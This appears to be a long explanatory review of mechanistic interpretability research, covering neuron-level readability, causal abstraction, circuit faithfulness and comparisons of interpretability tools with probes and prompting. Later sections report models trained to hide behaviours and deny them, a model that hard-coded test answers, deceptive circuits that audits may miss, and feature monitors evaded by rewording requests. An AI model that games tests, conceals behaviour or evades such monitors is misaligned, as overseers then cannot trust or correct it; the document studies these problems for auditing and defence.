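Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, makes a much broader claim. Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, helped write *Zoom In* and had the initial idea for OpenAI's attempt to explain neurons with GPT-4. The essay argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition, including Cammarata's own. Cammarata describes the essay as informal and as a working hypothesis.

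According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now believes that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape common to cats and cars. This contradicts the 2020 finding that no shared visual detail explained the neuron. If the new reading is right, the neuron has a single meaning, but we still can't tell from its firing whether the image shows a cat or a car.

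The car detector seemed to spread into dog neurons, but Cammarata reports that nothing later in the network uses that combination to recover the car. Cammarata knows of no published circuit that spreads a feature across neurons and later recovers it.

According to the essay, InceptionV1's late layers were unreadable because of the network's architecture, and weak interpretability tools made them look worse. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

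Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. For example, the small ones had one neuron for cars in general, and larger ones had separate neurons for many kinds of car. This is the essay's most useful evidence, because under superposition a network short of neurons should instead use the same neuron for unrelated things. The result comes from image models, though, and the original architecture still produces messy deep layers when Cammarata retrains it.

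Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what the essay calls *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron adds related meanings during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might conclude that it responds to unrelated things.

In Cammarata's preliminary figures from Qwen3-32B, an open language model, around 90% of poles mainly do a single job, though many also have minor offshoots of it. Roughly 7% do two related jobs, and Cammarata can't yet explain the other 2–4%. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Raters could disagree about whether steam engines are an offshoot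 of the *Titanic* or a second job, so the 90% figure depends heavily on the rater.

### Testing the neurons of one recent model

In November, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which reports measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Its MLP layers consist of many separate blocks, called experts, and a *router* chooses a few of them for each token.

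The researchers first tested how many neurons the model needs for each token. They kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in a layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. This suggests that weak activations, which are the hardest to interpret, contribute little to most predictions, although a small average increase in loss doesn't rule out damage to rare abilities.

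They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by function, tracing which earlier neurons caused each activation and which later ones used it. Activations with similar connections form a *mode*, so two passages on different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron has the same function in both. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. Exceptions included a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

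AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, which the researchers tested in several ways:

- **Detection.** A language model that had read the description could tell passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy.
- **Simulation.** The researchers switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
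- **Writing new text.** From the description, a language model wrote passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is fairly easy, because random text rarely resembles the neuron's subject. A test of whether a description is precise would have to include near misses, such as passages about Utah for the Colorado neuron. The other results are more convincing, because it would be hard to predict from a vague description how strongly a neuron fires on each token, or what would make it fire harder than any existing text does.

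Figures like these support reading neurons directly only if arbitrary directions in the same layer do worse. Inputs that strongly activate a random direction might also share a theme, and automated scores have failed to distinguish trained models from random ones. Tigges and colleagues therefore included random directions as a baseline in their study of what neurons compute.

Other November work looked at what neurons add to the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" on two prompts with little in common, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention "John", so a neuron can look confusing to anyone who examines only its inputs.

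A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so one that represented two unrelated concepts would tend to push the model towards both at once. Shone and Dunlap found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented related concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that neurons can steer a model about as well as trained methods can and help auditors find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

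### Objections to the neuron results

The essay drew a lot of praise, but it also had some prominent critics. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University, a co-author of the 2023 study that found high error rates, called it little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and objected that the essay would give the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

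The November paper partly answers Potts, because it replaces a personal impression with tests on an open model. It doesn't answer Hilton, because a person can know what most neurons respond to and still not know how the model reaches its answers.

In Transluce's work, Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, even for simple tasks such as verb agreement and state capitals. More complex behaviour would presumably involve many more neurons. Their method also holds attention patterns fixed when it estimates influence, so, like attribution graphs, it misses any influence that works by changing those patterns. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, doesn't expect neurons to be enough. In *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Cognitive Revolution, he called MLP layers fairly sparse and tractable already,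 but expected the residual stream and attention to need other tools.

The pruning result also may not hold for other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number per token rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. Tracing a prediction therefore gets harder as models grow, because the difficulty depends on the number of neurons rather than the share.

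Goodfire's 7.8% figure also leaves out an expert that is active on every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if the rule ranks all those neurons together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked selective largely because the router sends each expert similar tokens. inneratom-ai hasn't yet checked this in the model Goodfire used, where the router's choice depends much less on the token.

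The choice of text matters too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters points out that people want interpretability mainly for behaviour nobody expected, so descriptions that work on ordinary text may fail where they would be most useful. The post suggests testing them on gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and invented patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron labelled "Colorado" based on ordinary web pages might do something else on such inputs.

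### What would decide the question

Finding more readable or unreadable neurons won't settle whether a model uses superposition. Unreadable neurons don't prove it, because *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways for a neuron to respond to several things, one of which is that features don't line up with neurons. Readable neurons also wouldn't rule out superposition everywhere in the model.

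The best experiment would extend Cammarata's comparison of model sizes to language models. Researchers would train several models on the same text, changing only the number of neurons, and then pick neurons at random. For each, they would collect passages across its whole range of activation, including the unusual kinds of text that testingthewaters lists. Raters would judge whether the passages share a meaning, without knowing where they came from. If neurons are shared, those in smaller models should respond to more unrelated things. If Cammarata is right, they should have broader but still coherent meanings.

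The raters would also need to see passages from random directions, and fakes made by mixing passages from two unrelated neurons. People are good at inventing connections, and if raters found a common meaning in half of the fakes, 90% for real neurons would be much less impressive. inneratom-ai plan a labelling study of Cammarata's 90% claim, and this control would make its result much easier to interpret.

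A second test should check whether the descriptions capture what the model uses. Tigges and colleagues restored one neuron's activations from its description. Researchers could do this for every neuron in a layer at once, then repeat it with a transcoder's entries and with random directions. If small errors in the descriptions added up until the model stopped working, that would mean much of the information lies in combinations of neurons or in activations too weak for the descriptions to cover. If the model kept most of its abilities, and the neuron descriptions did at least as well as the transcoder's, there would be little reason to train a transcoder for that layer.

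## What theory says about finding and checking an explanation

Researchers need a standard for when a description of a network is correct, whether it is in terms of neurons, latents or attention heads. The most developed standard is *causal abstraction*. An algorithm meets it if changing a value inside the algorithm always has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching part of the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) present it in *Causal Abstraction* as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

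### Matching an algorithm to a network

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the test with a network that adds three numbers, $x+y+z$. A person might add the first two and then the third. To find out whether the network does the same, a researcher picks a place $L$ that might hold $x+y$ and carries out an *interchange intervention*:

1. Run the network on a source input, such as (4, 5, 6), and save the activation at $L$.
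2. Run it on a base input, such as (1, 2, 3), but overwrite the activation at $L$ with the saved one.
3. Make the same change in the algorithm by replacing 1 + 2 with 4 + 5. The algorithm's answer is now 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Check whether the network also answers 12.

The network step is ordinary activation patching. The algorithm also predicts the exact answer, whereas patching alone shows only whether an activation matters.

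An answer of 12 looks like a success, but a network that keeps $y+z$ at $L$ would also give 12, because 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. Another source input separates the two hypotheses:

| What $L$ holds | Answer with source (4, 5, 6) | Answer with source (4, 5, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| $x+y$ | 12 | 12 |
| $y+z$ | 12 | 14 |
| $x$ only | 9 | 9 |
| $x+y+z$ | 15 | 17 |

The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network only if

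$$N_{L\leftarrow s}(b) = A_{S\leftarrow s}(b)$$

for every base input $b$ and source input $s$. The left side is the network's answer to $b$ when $L$ holds its activation from $s$. The right side is the algorithm's answer when its intermediate value $S$ comes from $s$. The same must hold for every other intermediate value. Most networks have too many pairs of inputs to try them all, so researchers report the share of sampled pairs on which the answers match.

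### When any network matches any algorithm

A network may spread $x+y$ over many neurons that also hold other things. Researchers therefore apply a reversible function, an *alignment map*, to the activations, swap part of the result and convert it back. They usually allow only linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, and under fairly weak assumptions, researchers can map any network perfectly onto any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. A flexible enough map can then identify the input from its activation and look up whatever value the algorithm needs, so the map does the computing instead of the network.

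This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues used flexible maps to match language models with random weights to an algorithm for choosing between Mary and John, and reached 100% accuracy on the interchange test. These models had learned nothing, so the perfect score was not evidence that they used the algorithm.

Linear maps avoid the problem only if the network's features are linear, and the circular features for days of the week show that some are not. A map's complexity could itself indicate what a network has learned, because simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training went on. But Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy.

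### Many explanations of one logic function

Several explanations can pass the same tests even without elaborate maps. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) showed this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

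Two neurons with made-up values show how the ambiguity arises:

| Inputs | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

A researcher could say that neuron 1 detects "at least one input is 1" (any value above 0.5), that neuron 2 detects "both are 1" (any value above 2.5), and that the network combines them into "at least one but not both". An explanation that exchanges the two neurons' roles fits all four rows equally well. An interchange intervention can distinguish the two explanations. If we copy neuron 1's value from the input (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1), the network's output should stay at 1 under the original explanation and become 0 under the exchanged one.

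In the trained network, far more explanations passed the field's usual tests. Researchers often find a circuit first and then interpret it, as Wang and colleagues did in GPT-2 small. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for it in the activations. Méloux and colleagues tried this with two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to place them in the network that passed every interchange test. Most of these explanations are incompatible, because they describe different steps or place the same steps in different parts of the network.

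When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first one. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, though with no clear further drop beyond four functions. A language model uses the same neurons for a huge number of tasks, so it might have fewer competing explanations than its size suggests. Still, a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

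Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one in these experiments. Nobody can count the competing explanations in a language model, because there are too many combinations of components to check. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads alone can form about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets.

### Scoring an explanation by what it can prove

Compact proofs can rank rival explanations. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, and Wu and colleagues later applied it to group-operation networks. Researchers turn an explanation into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for the network. A good explanation should make the calculation short and the guaranteed minimum high. A wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee, but it leads to a low minimum or a long calculation. According to *Evaluating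 Explanations* (2025), the method therefore rewards explanations that are both accurate and simple, however researchers found them.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task with about 16.8 million possible inputs. Each transformer has one attention head and no MLP layer. The head gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next lower number, and copies what it attends to. The table gives averages over all the transformers for three of the 102 proof methods the team tried.

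| Proof | What it takes from the explanation | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing (it runs every input) | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The network splits into separate paths, and the order of the numbers hardly matters | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Attention also depends almost entirely on a number's size | 2 million | 70.2% |

The cubic proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Attention takes a weighted average, so if the network is right on every such simplified version of an input, it is also right on the input itself. The sub-cubic proof is shorter but gives a weaker guarantee, because its description of attention is only approximate. Among proofs of similar length, Gross and colleagues found stronger guarantees for networks that fitted this description more closely.

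The method has been limited to small networks because a proof, unlike an ablation, must cover the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. In these transformers, the attention scores come from several matrices multiplied together. Approximating the product causes only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound grew by orders of magnitude and the guarantee became useless. In a model with dozens of layers, errors can build up in many more places. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they don't build up in practice, and suggest estimating typical behaviour instead of proving a bound on the worst case.

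A proof also needs an exact definition of success, which exists for picking the largest number but not for honesty. Later work has made more progress on deeper explanations than on larger networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) uses a formal proof to explain how the MLP layer does its part of modular addition, a step that Nanda and colleagues had left unexplained.

### Stand-ins that change when a sentence is reworded

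Guarantees about part of a network are easier to get. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a search for circuits that provably agree with a vision model over a continuous range of inputs. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, September 2026) applies this kind of verification to the sparse autoencoders and transcoders of language models. Researchers read features from these stand-ins instead of from the model. Ladner and Althoff assume that if a model is robust to rewording, a good stand-in's strongest features should survive rewording too.

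They first tried rewording sentences in five families of open models. In GPT-2's autoencoders, replacing one word with a synonym preserved about 11 of the 20 strongest features, averaged over layers, and a full paraphrase preserved about 5. GPT-2's transcoders kept about 18 and 14, and the other models' stand-ins fell within this range. In one example, the leading features for the word "culture" changed from ones about pathogens to ones about workplaces, so screening requests by their features would have let through a request about growing a pathogen.

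Trying out paraphrases can reveal failures but can't show that there are no worse ones. Ladner and Althoff therefore define a stand-in $T$ for an MLP layer $M$ as *δ-equivalent* to it if

$$\max_i\,\lvert M_i(h) - T_i(h)\rvert \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in H$$

Here $i$ indexes the entries of the output vector, and $H$ is a continuous region that contains the activations from many rewordings of a sentence. For an autoencoder, $M(h)$ is $h$. A verification program calculates an upper bound on the stand-in's error across $H$, and deliberate attacks find an error that the stand-in actually reaches, so the true worst case lies between the two.

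For GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 1, the certified limit on the error was below 1, which is about as much as rewording can change the model's own activations. Both the certified limit and the errors found by attack were larger in later layers, so the increase isn't explained by the verifier overestimating the error. Retraining the layer-6 autoencoder to reduce the certified limit cut it by about 90%, but even then only two or three of the 20 strongest features were certain to survive rewording.

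Much of this instability may come from the model itself, since GPT-2 changed its next-word prediction in 21% of cases when a single word was replaced with a synonym. A synonym can also change what a sentence means, and then the features ought to change. A feature's label may therefore still be right for the prompt on which someone read it, but the results show that a low average error on ordinary text is poor evidence about reworded prompts. That is a serious weakness if people may reword requests to avoid detection. The guarantees cover one layer at a time, mostly in GPT-2, and verifiers can't yet combine them for a whole model. Ladner and Althoff add that even a faithful stand-in may have no feature for something dangerous.

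### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Researchers can take circuits directly from a model without a stand-in, but they still need a score to choose between them. Miller and colleagues had found that faithfulness scores depend on technical choices. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether a worse circuit can get a better score even when both circuits are the same size and go through the same procedure.

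One study measured faithfulness as how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the model's on 100 prompts. It then used 100 other prompts to measure how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model (or, on a task about comparing years, a correct answer). On four tasks in pretrained language models, the study compared pairs of circuits found by the same search program. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the program, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts.

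With the common method of replacing signals outside the circuit with signals from another prompt, choosing the wrong circuit usually led to a small loss, averaging 1 to 2 percentage points. Setting those signals to zero can be much worse. When Geng and colleagues made their own variants of the circuit for comparing years, zeroing gave the worse circuit the better score in 53% of pairs, with an average loss of 26 points.

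They attribute the errors to *context distortion*. Replacing the signals outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the parts inside it, so a circuit can score well because it works well with the replacements rather than because it does what the model does. To test this, they restored some of the original signals in 100 pairs with persistent errors. In 96 pairs, at least one such repair gave the better circuit the higher score and also worked on new prompts. This is good evidence that the replacements contribute to the errors, but it doesn't show how often they cause errors in general, because the team selected the pairs and tried up to 50 repairs on each.

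The two measures should also sometimes disagree, since a circuit can match the model's probabilities closely and still get a near tie wrong. The measure on new prompts doesn't test mechanism directly either, because it too replaces signals and looks only at answers. So the study doesn't show that published circuits are wrong, and Wang's circuit gave the model's answer 99% of the time. But a small lead in faithfulness doesn't show that one circuit is closer to the real mechanism than another. Better search programs won't fix this, since they may find the better circuit and then reject it.

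### What it means to find no deceptive circuit

Small networks trained on modular addition can learn either of two algorithms, called "clock" and "pizza", depending on the training settings. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a single network can contain both. A stand-in that perfectly copied the outputs of a "clock" network could therefore use "pizza".

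Barez and colleagues call this the *proxy fidelity problem*. If researchers search a stand-in for circuits involved in deception and find none, they can conclude only that they found none in the stand-in. The original model may still deceive people, because the stand-in may lack the relevant feature or reach the same outputs in another way. The search may also have missed the inputs that trigger the deception. If a model deceives on one prompt in a million, a stand-in can fail to reproduce this with almost no effect on its average error.

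A positive finding is easier to check than a negative one. If a feature in the stand-in seems to cause a lie, researchers can suppress the matching direction in the original model and see whether the lie stops. They can't run this test if they find no such feature. Failing to find a deceptive circuit is therefore weak evidence that none exists, unless the researchers also report which inputs they used, how much of the model's behaviour the stand-in fails to reproduce, and whether the same search can find a deliberately planted deceptive mechanism.

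Barez and colleagues suggest using interchange interventions to test whether a stand-in and its original work the same way. They also propose looking for a theorem that limits how different two networks' computations can be when their outputs agree to a given precision.

### Can a science work with several approximate explanations?

Méloux and colleagues, who found the thousands of XOR explanations, consider the possibility that having many doesn't matter. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe motion in different terms but make the same predictions. On this view, an explanation has to help people predict and control a network, but it need not be the only one that does.

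An explanation need not be exact. *Causal Abstraction* formally defines graded faithfulness, which allows an algorithm to be partly right. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) combines several partly faithful algorithms. Its running example is a version of GPT-2 small trained to add three numbers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that how well an explanation fits a model is a well-defined question. But CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, thinks the field still needs a clearer account of what counts as a circuit or a computation in a network.

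*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) gives the most practical version of this reply. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a dead salmon in a brain scanner seemed to react to photographs of people, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of comparisons they made. Interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives. A random network is an obvious control, and it would have shown the problem with the flexible alignment maps, which scored 100% on networks that had learned nothing.

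This is a good answer for many uses. Someone who wants to correct a particular error can work with any explanation that predicts which change will correct it. The comparison with physics is weaker for safety claims, because physicists can derive one formulation of mechanics from the other and so know that the two agree wherever both apply. Two explanations of a language model may agree on every prompt researchers have tried and disagree on the next one. Anyone who finds such a prompt can run the model on it and reject at least one explanation. But a claim that a model never deceives people also covers prompts nobody has thought of trying.

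## Do the tools beat simpler methods?

An approximate explanation is still useful if it helps people do something better than they could without it. Researchers can find out whether it does only by comparing their tools with the alternatives. A readable label on a latent may not match anything the model learned, and even if it does, a much simpler method may work as well.

Three simpler methods appear in most comparisons. *Prompting* means telling a model in words what to do, or asking it about a text, with no access to its internals. A *linear probe* uses the model's activations but doesn't explain them. Researchers collect texts with and without some property and fit one direction $w$, so that $w \cdot h$ is high when the activations $h$ come from a text with the property. *Fine-tuning* trains the model further on examples of the wanted behaviour. LoRA, a version that needs less memory,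 leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them.

The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another:

$$w = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}$$

Adding a multiple of $w$ to the activations then steers the model towards the property.

Sparse autoencoders are at a disadvantage against these methods because they learn their directions without labels, while a probe is trained on labeled examples of the target concept. But researchers can train a probe only for a concept they have already thought to look for.

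### Readable latents from untrained networks

One basic test is to compare a tool's results on a trained network with its results on a network that has learned nothing. Automated scores for labels fail this test. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, latents from transformers with random weights often scored about as well as latents from trained ones.

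Even a transformer with random weights starts from a different vector for each token, and its residual stream carries that vector forward. An autoencoder can therefore find latents in it that respond to a single word and are easy to describe, so a high score means little until researchers run the same test on a random network.

Good reconstruction is also weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from known features so they could count how many an autoencoder found. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variance. This is possible because many wrong directions can add up to nearly the right vector. The artificial data may be harder or easier than a language model's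 activations, so the 7–9% isn't an estimate for real models.

### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested autoencoders on the practical task of detecting prompts whose author wants help doing harm. They chose a version of the task where they expected autoencoders to do well. An ordinary probe can use every dimension of the activations, so it might rely on accidental patterns in its training data. A probe restricted to a few meaningful latents should do this less and therefore cope better with unfamiliar prompts.

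They trained the probes on Gemma 2 9B's activations for 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts included a *jailbreak*, text meant to get around a model's safeguards. Some harmless ones contained alarming text but asked only for something like a word count. The 3,850 test prompts came from other datasets, and their jailbreaks and alarming but harmless requests were different from those used in training.

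The researchers measured success by *AUROC*, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes that used a single latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fitted it well but did worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

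Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts when it was trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the autoencoder had discarded some relevant information. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the failure came from this loss. Harmful intent may also be a mixture of many concepts that no short list of latents can capture.

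This task alone is weak evidence, because a rival that scores 0.999 leaves almost no room for improvement. But Kantamneni and others compared the two kinds of probe on a wide range of datasets at about the same time, and autoencoders rarely did better. The exceptions were mostly cases where many labels were wrong or examples were scarce. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers recall that autoencoders repeatedly seemed to have an advantage, which disappeared after a hard search for a strong baseline. They had wanted autoencoders to do better, which makes the negative result more credible.

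### Steering and detection on one scale

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on each of two tasks: detecting a concept in a text and steering a model to write about it. It used two Gemma 2 models and tested 500 concepts at each of four layers. The concepts came from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents, so an autoencoder always had a latent that was supposed to match the concept.

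For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($i$) and read fluently ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but a single 0 makes the overall score 0. A method therefore can't score well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" whatever the question. The table shows averages over the four layers.

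| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting the words in the text | 0.914 | – |

Choosing the autoencoders' latents with labelled examples closed most of the gap in detection, so poor labels had caused much of it. But a classifier that only counts words, without using the model's internals, did about as well. Choosing latents this way didn't improve steering. The linear probe was among the best methods at detection but steered worse than the autoencoders, so the best direction for recognising a concept may not be a good one for producing it. The most successful internal method learned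 one direction per concept from labelled examples of both detection and steering, and scored 0.543 on steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer a partial rebuttal. They replaced the published labels with tags users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They matched latents to tags, kept the best matches and tuned the steering strength for each one. For several sites, steering came close to the LoRA score from AxBench but stayed below prompting.

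Some latents are therefore much better at steering than the earlier averages suggested. But Jørgensen and Hansen chose concepts that had a good latent, while someone who wants to steer a model usually starts with a concept, which may not have one. The new concepts were probably easier too, because prompting also scored higher on them. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as controlled damage to the model, and think it is more useful for research than for products.

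The effect of steering also varies from one input to the next, which average scores don't show. Tan and others reported in 2024 that the same steering vector could have very different effects on different prompts about the same concept. Many vectors still worked when the surrounding prompt changed, but for several concepts they became unreliable. The web-agent study found the same weakness after changing only the format of a list. Making the vector stronger doesn't solve this, because in AxBench every increase in strength made models worse at following instructions.

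Two other benchmarks from 2025 compare interpretability methods with each other. SAEBench, by Karvonen, Rager and others, scores more than 200 autoencoders on eight measures, including some practical tasks. Gains in reconstruction and sparsity, the usual measures, didn't reliably lead to gains on the other measures.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, by Mueller and others, tests whether methods can find which parts of a model matter for a task and where the model stores a particular intermediate value. On the second test, the best method learned its directions from interchange interventions, with the correct answers supplied. Sparse autoencoder latents did no better than the model's own neurons.

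### Can an investigator find more with them?

A tool that does worse than simpler methods in all these comparisons could still help someone work out what is wrong with a model. In 2026 several groups tested this by giving AI agents a model to investigate, with and without interpretability tools.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and was further trained not to confess it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with a model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had a second language model write varied passages for the tested model to continue, and did not use that model's internals.

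All five tools that used model internals did worse than the three best tools that didn't. On the models that were easiest to investigate, the internal tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained harder not to confess, they lowered it by almost 4 percentage points. Steering the target model towards honesty cut overall success to 22.3%, partly because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent followed up these false confessions.

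The three best tools came with a helper model that wrote many prompts, and without this help the same techniques did no better than chat, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate internal from external evidence. A more capable investigator might also get more out of the same tool. In a model that cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the test answers, the autoencoder showed latents for the format of competition problems, but the agent didn't use this evidence and kept asking generic coding questions.

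In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for another problem, which is that a tool can look useful only because nobody asked the model for an explanation it would have given. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. Some copies also learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to explain it falsely, and the rest had no training in explanation. An agent saw ten of a copy's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict others.

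They also proved a limit on how much any tool can add to the accuracy of the best possible predictor:

$$\text{gain} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

Here $I$ is the information that the tool's output $W$ adds about a new decision $Y$ beyond what the past decisions $D$, the model's explanation $V$ and the new case $X$ provide. If a truthful explanation reveals the whole rule, $I$ is zero and even a perfect tool can't help. If $I$ is 0.005 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm), the gain is at most 5 percentage points.

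When the model's explanations were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When the explanation was false or missing, gradient-based methods, which estimate how strongly each fact in the prompt affects the decision, added 3 to 5 points. Autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit, because their output mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt rather than which ones the model used to decide.

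Hidden rules that researchers train into a model may differ from behaviour that arises on its own. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore collected odd behaviour from models' ordinary answers and tested which changes to the prompt removed it. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30.

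Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It saw the conversation and, in some runs, could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads activations. The three tools tested were a sparse autoencoder, an *activation oracle* (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations), and a tool that writes free-form descriptions of activations. None of them made the predictions better than they were with the conversation alone. Two other companies' models did no better as predictors, and an overnight attempt by Claude Fable 5 to optimise the prompts and settings didn't help either.

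The reason resembles the one in *Pando*. The tools revealed what a model was representing, but the task depended on what determined its answer. Their output usually included both what an edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever linked them. One tool's output described a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Karvonen and colleagues allowed only tools that read activations, so they didn't test patching or steering, which researchers use to establish causes. Predicting the effect of an edit is also a different task from finding a hidden behaviour, which the same kinds of tools had helped with before.

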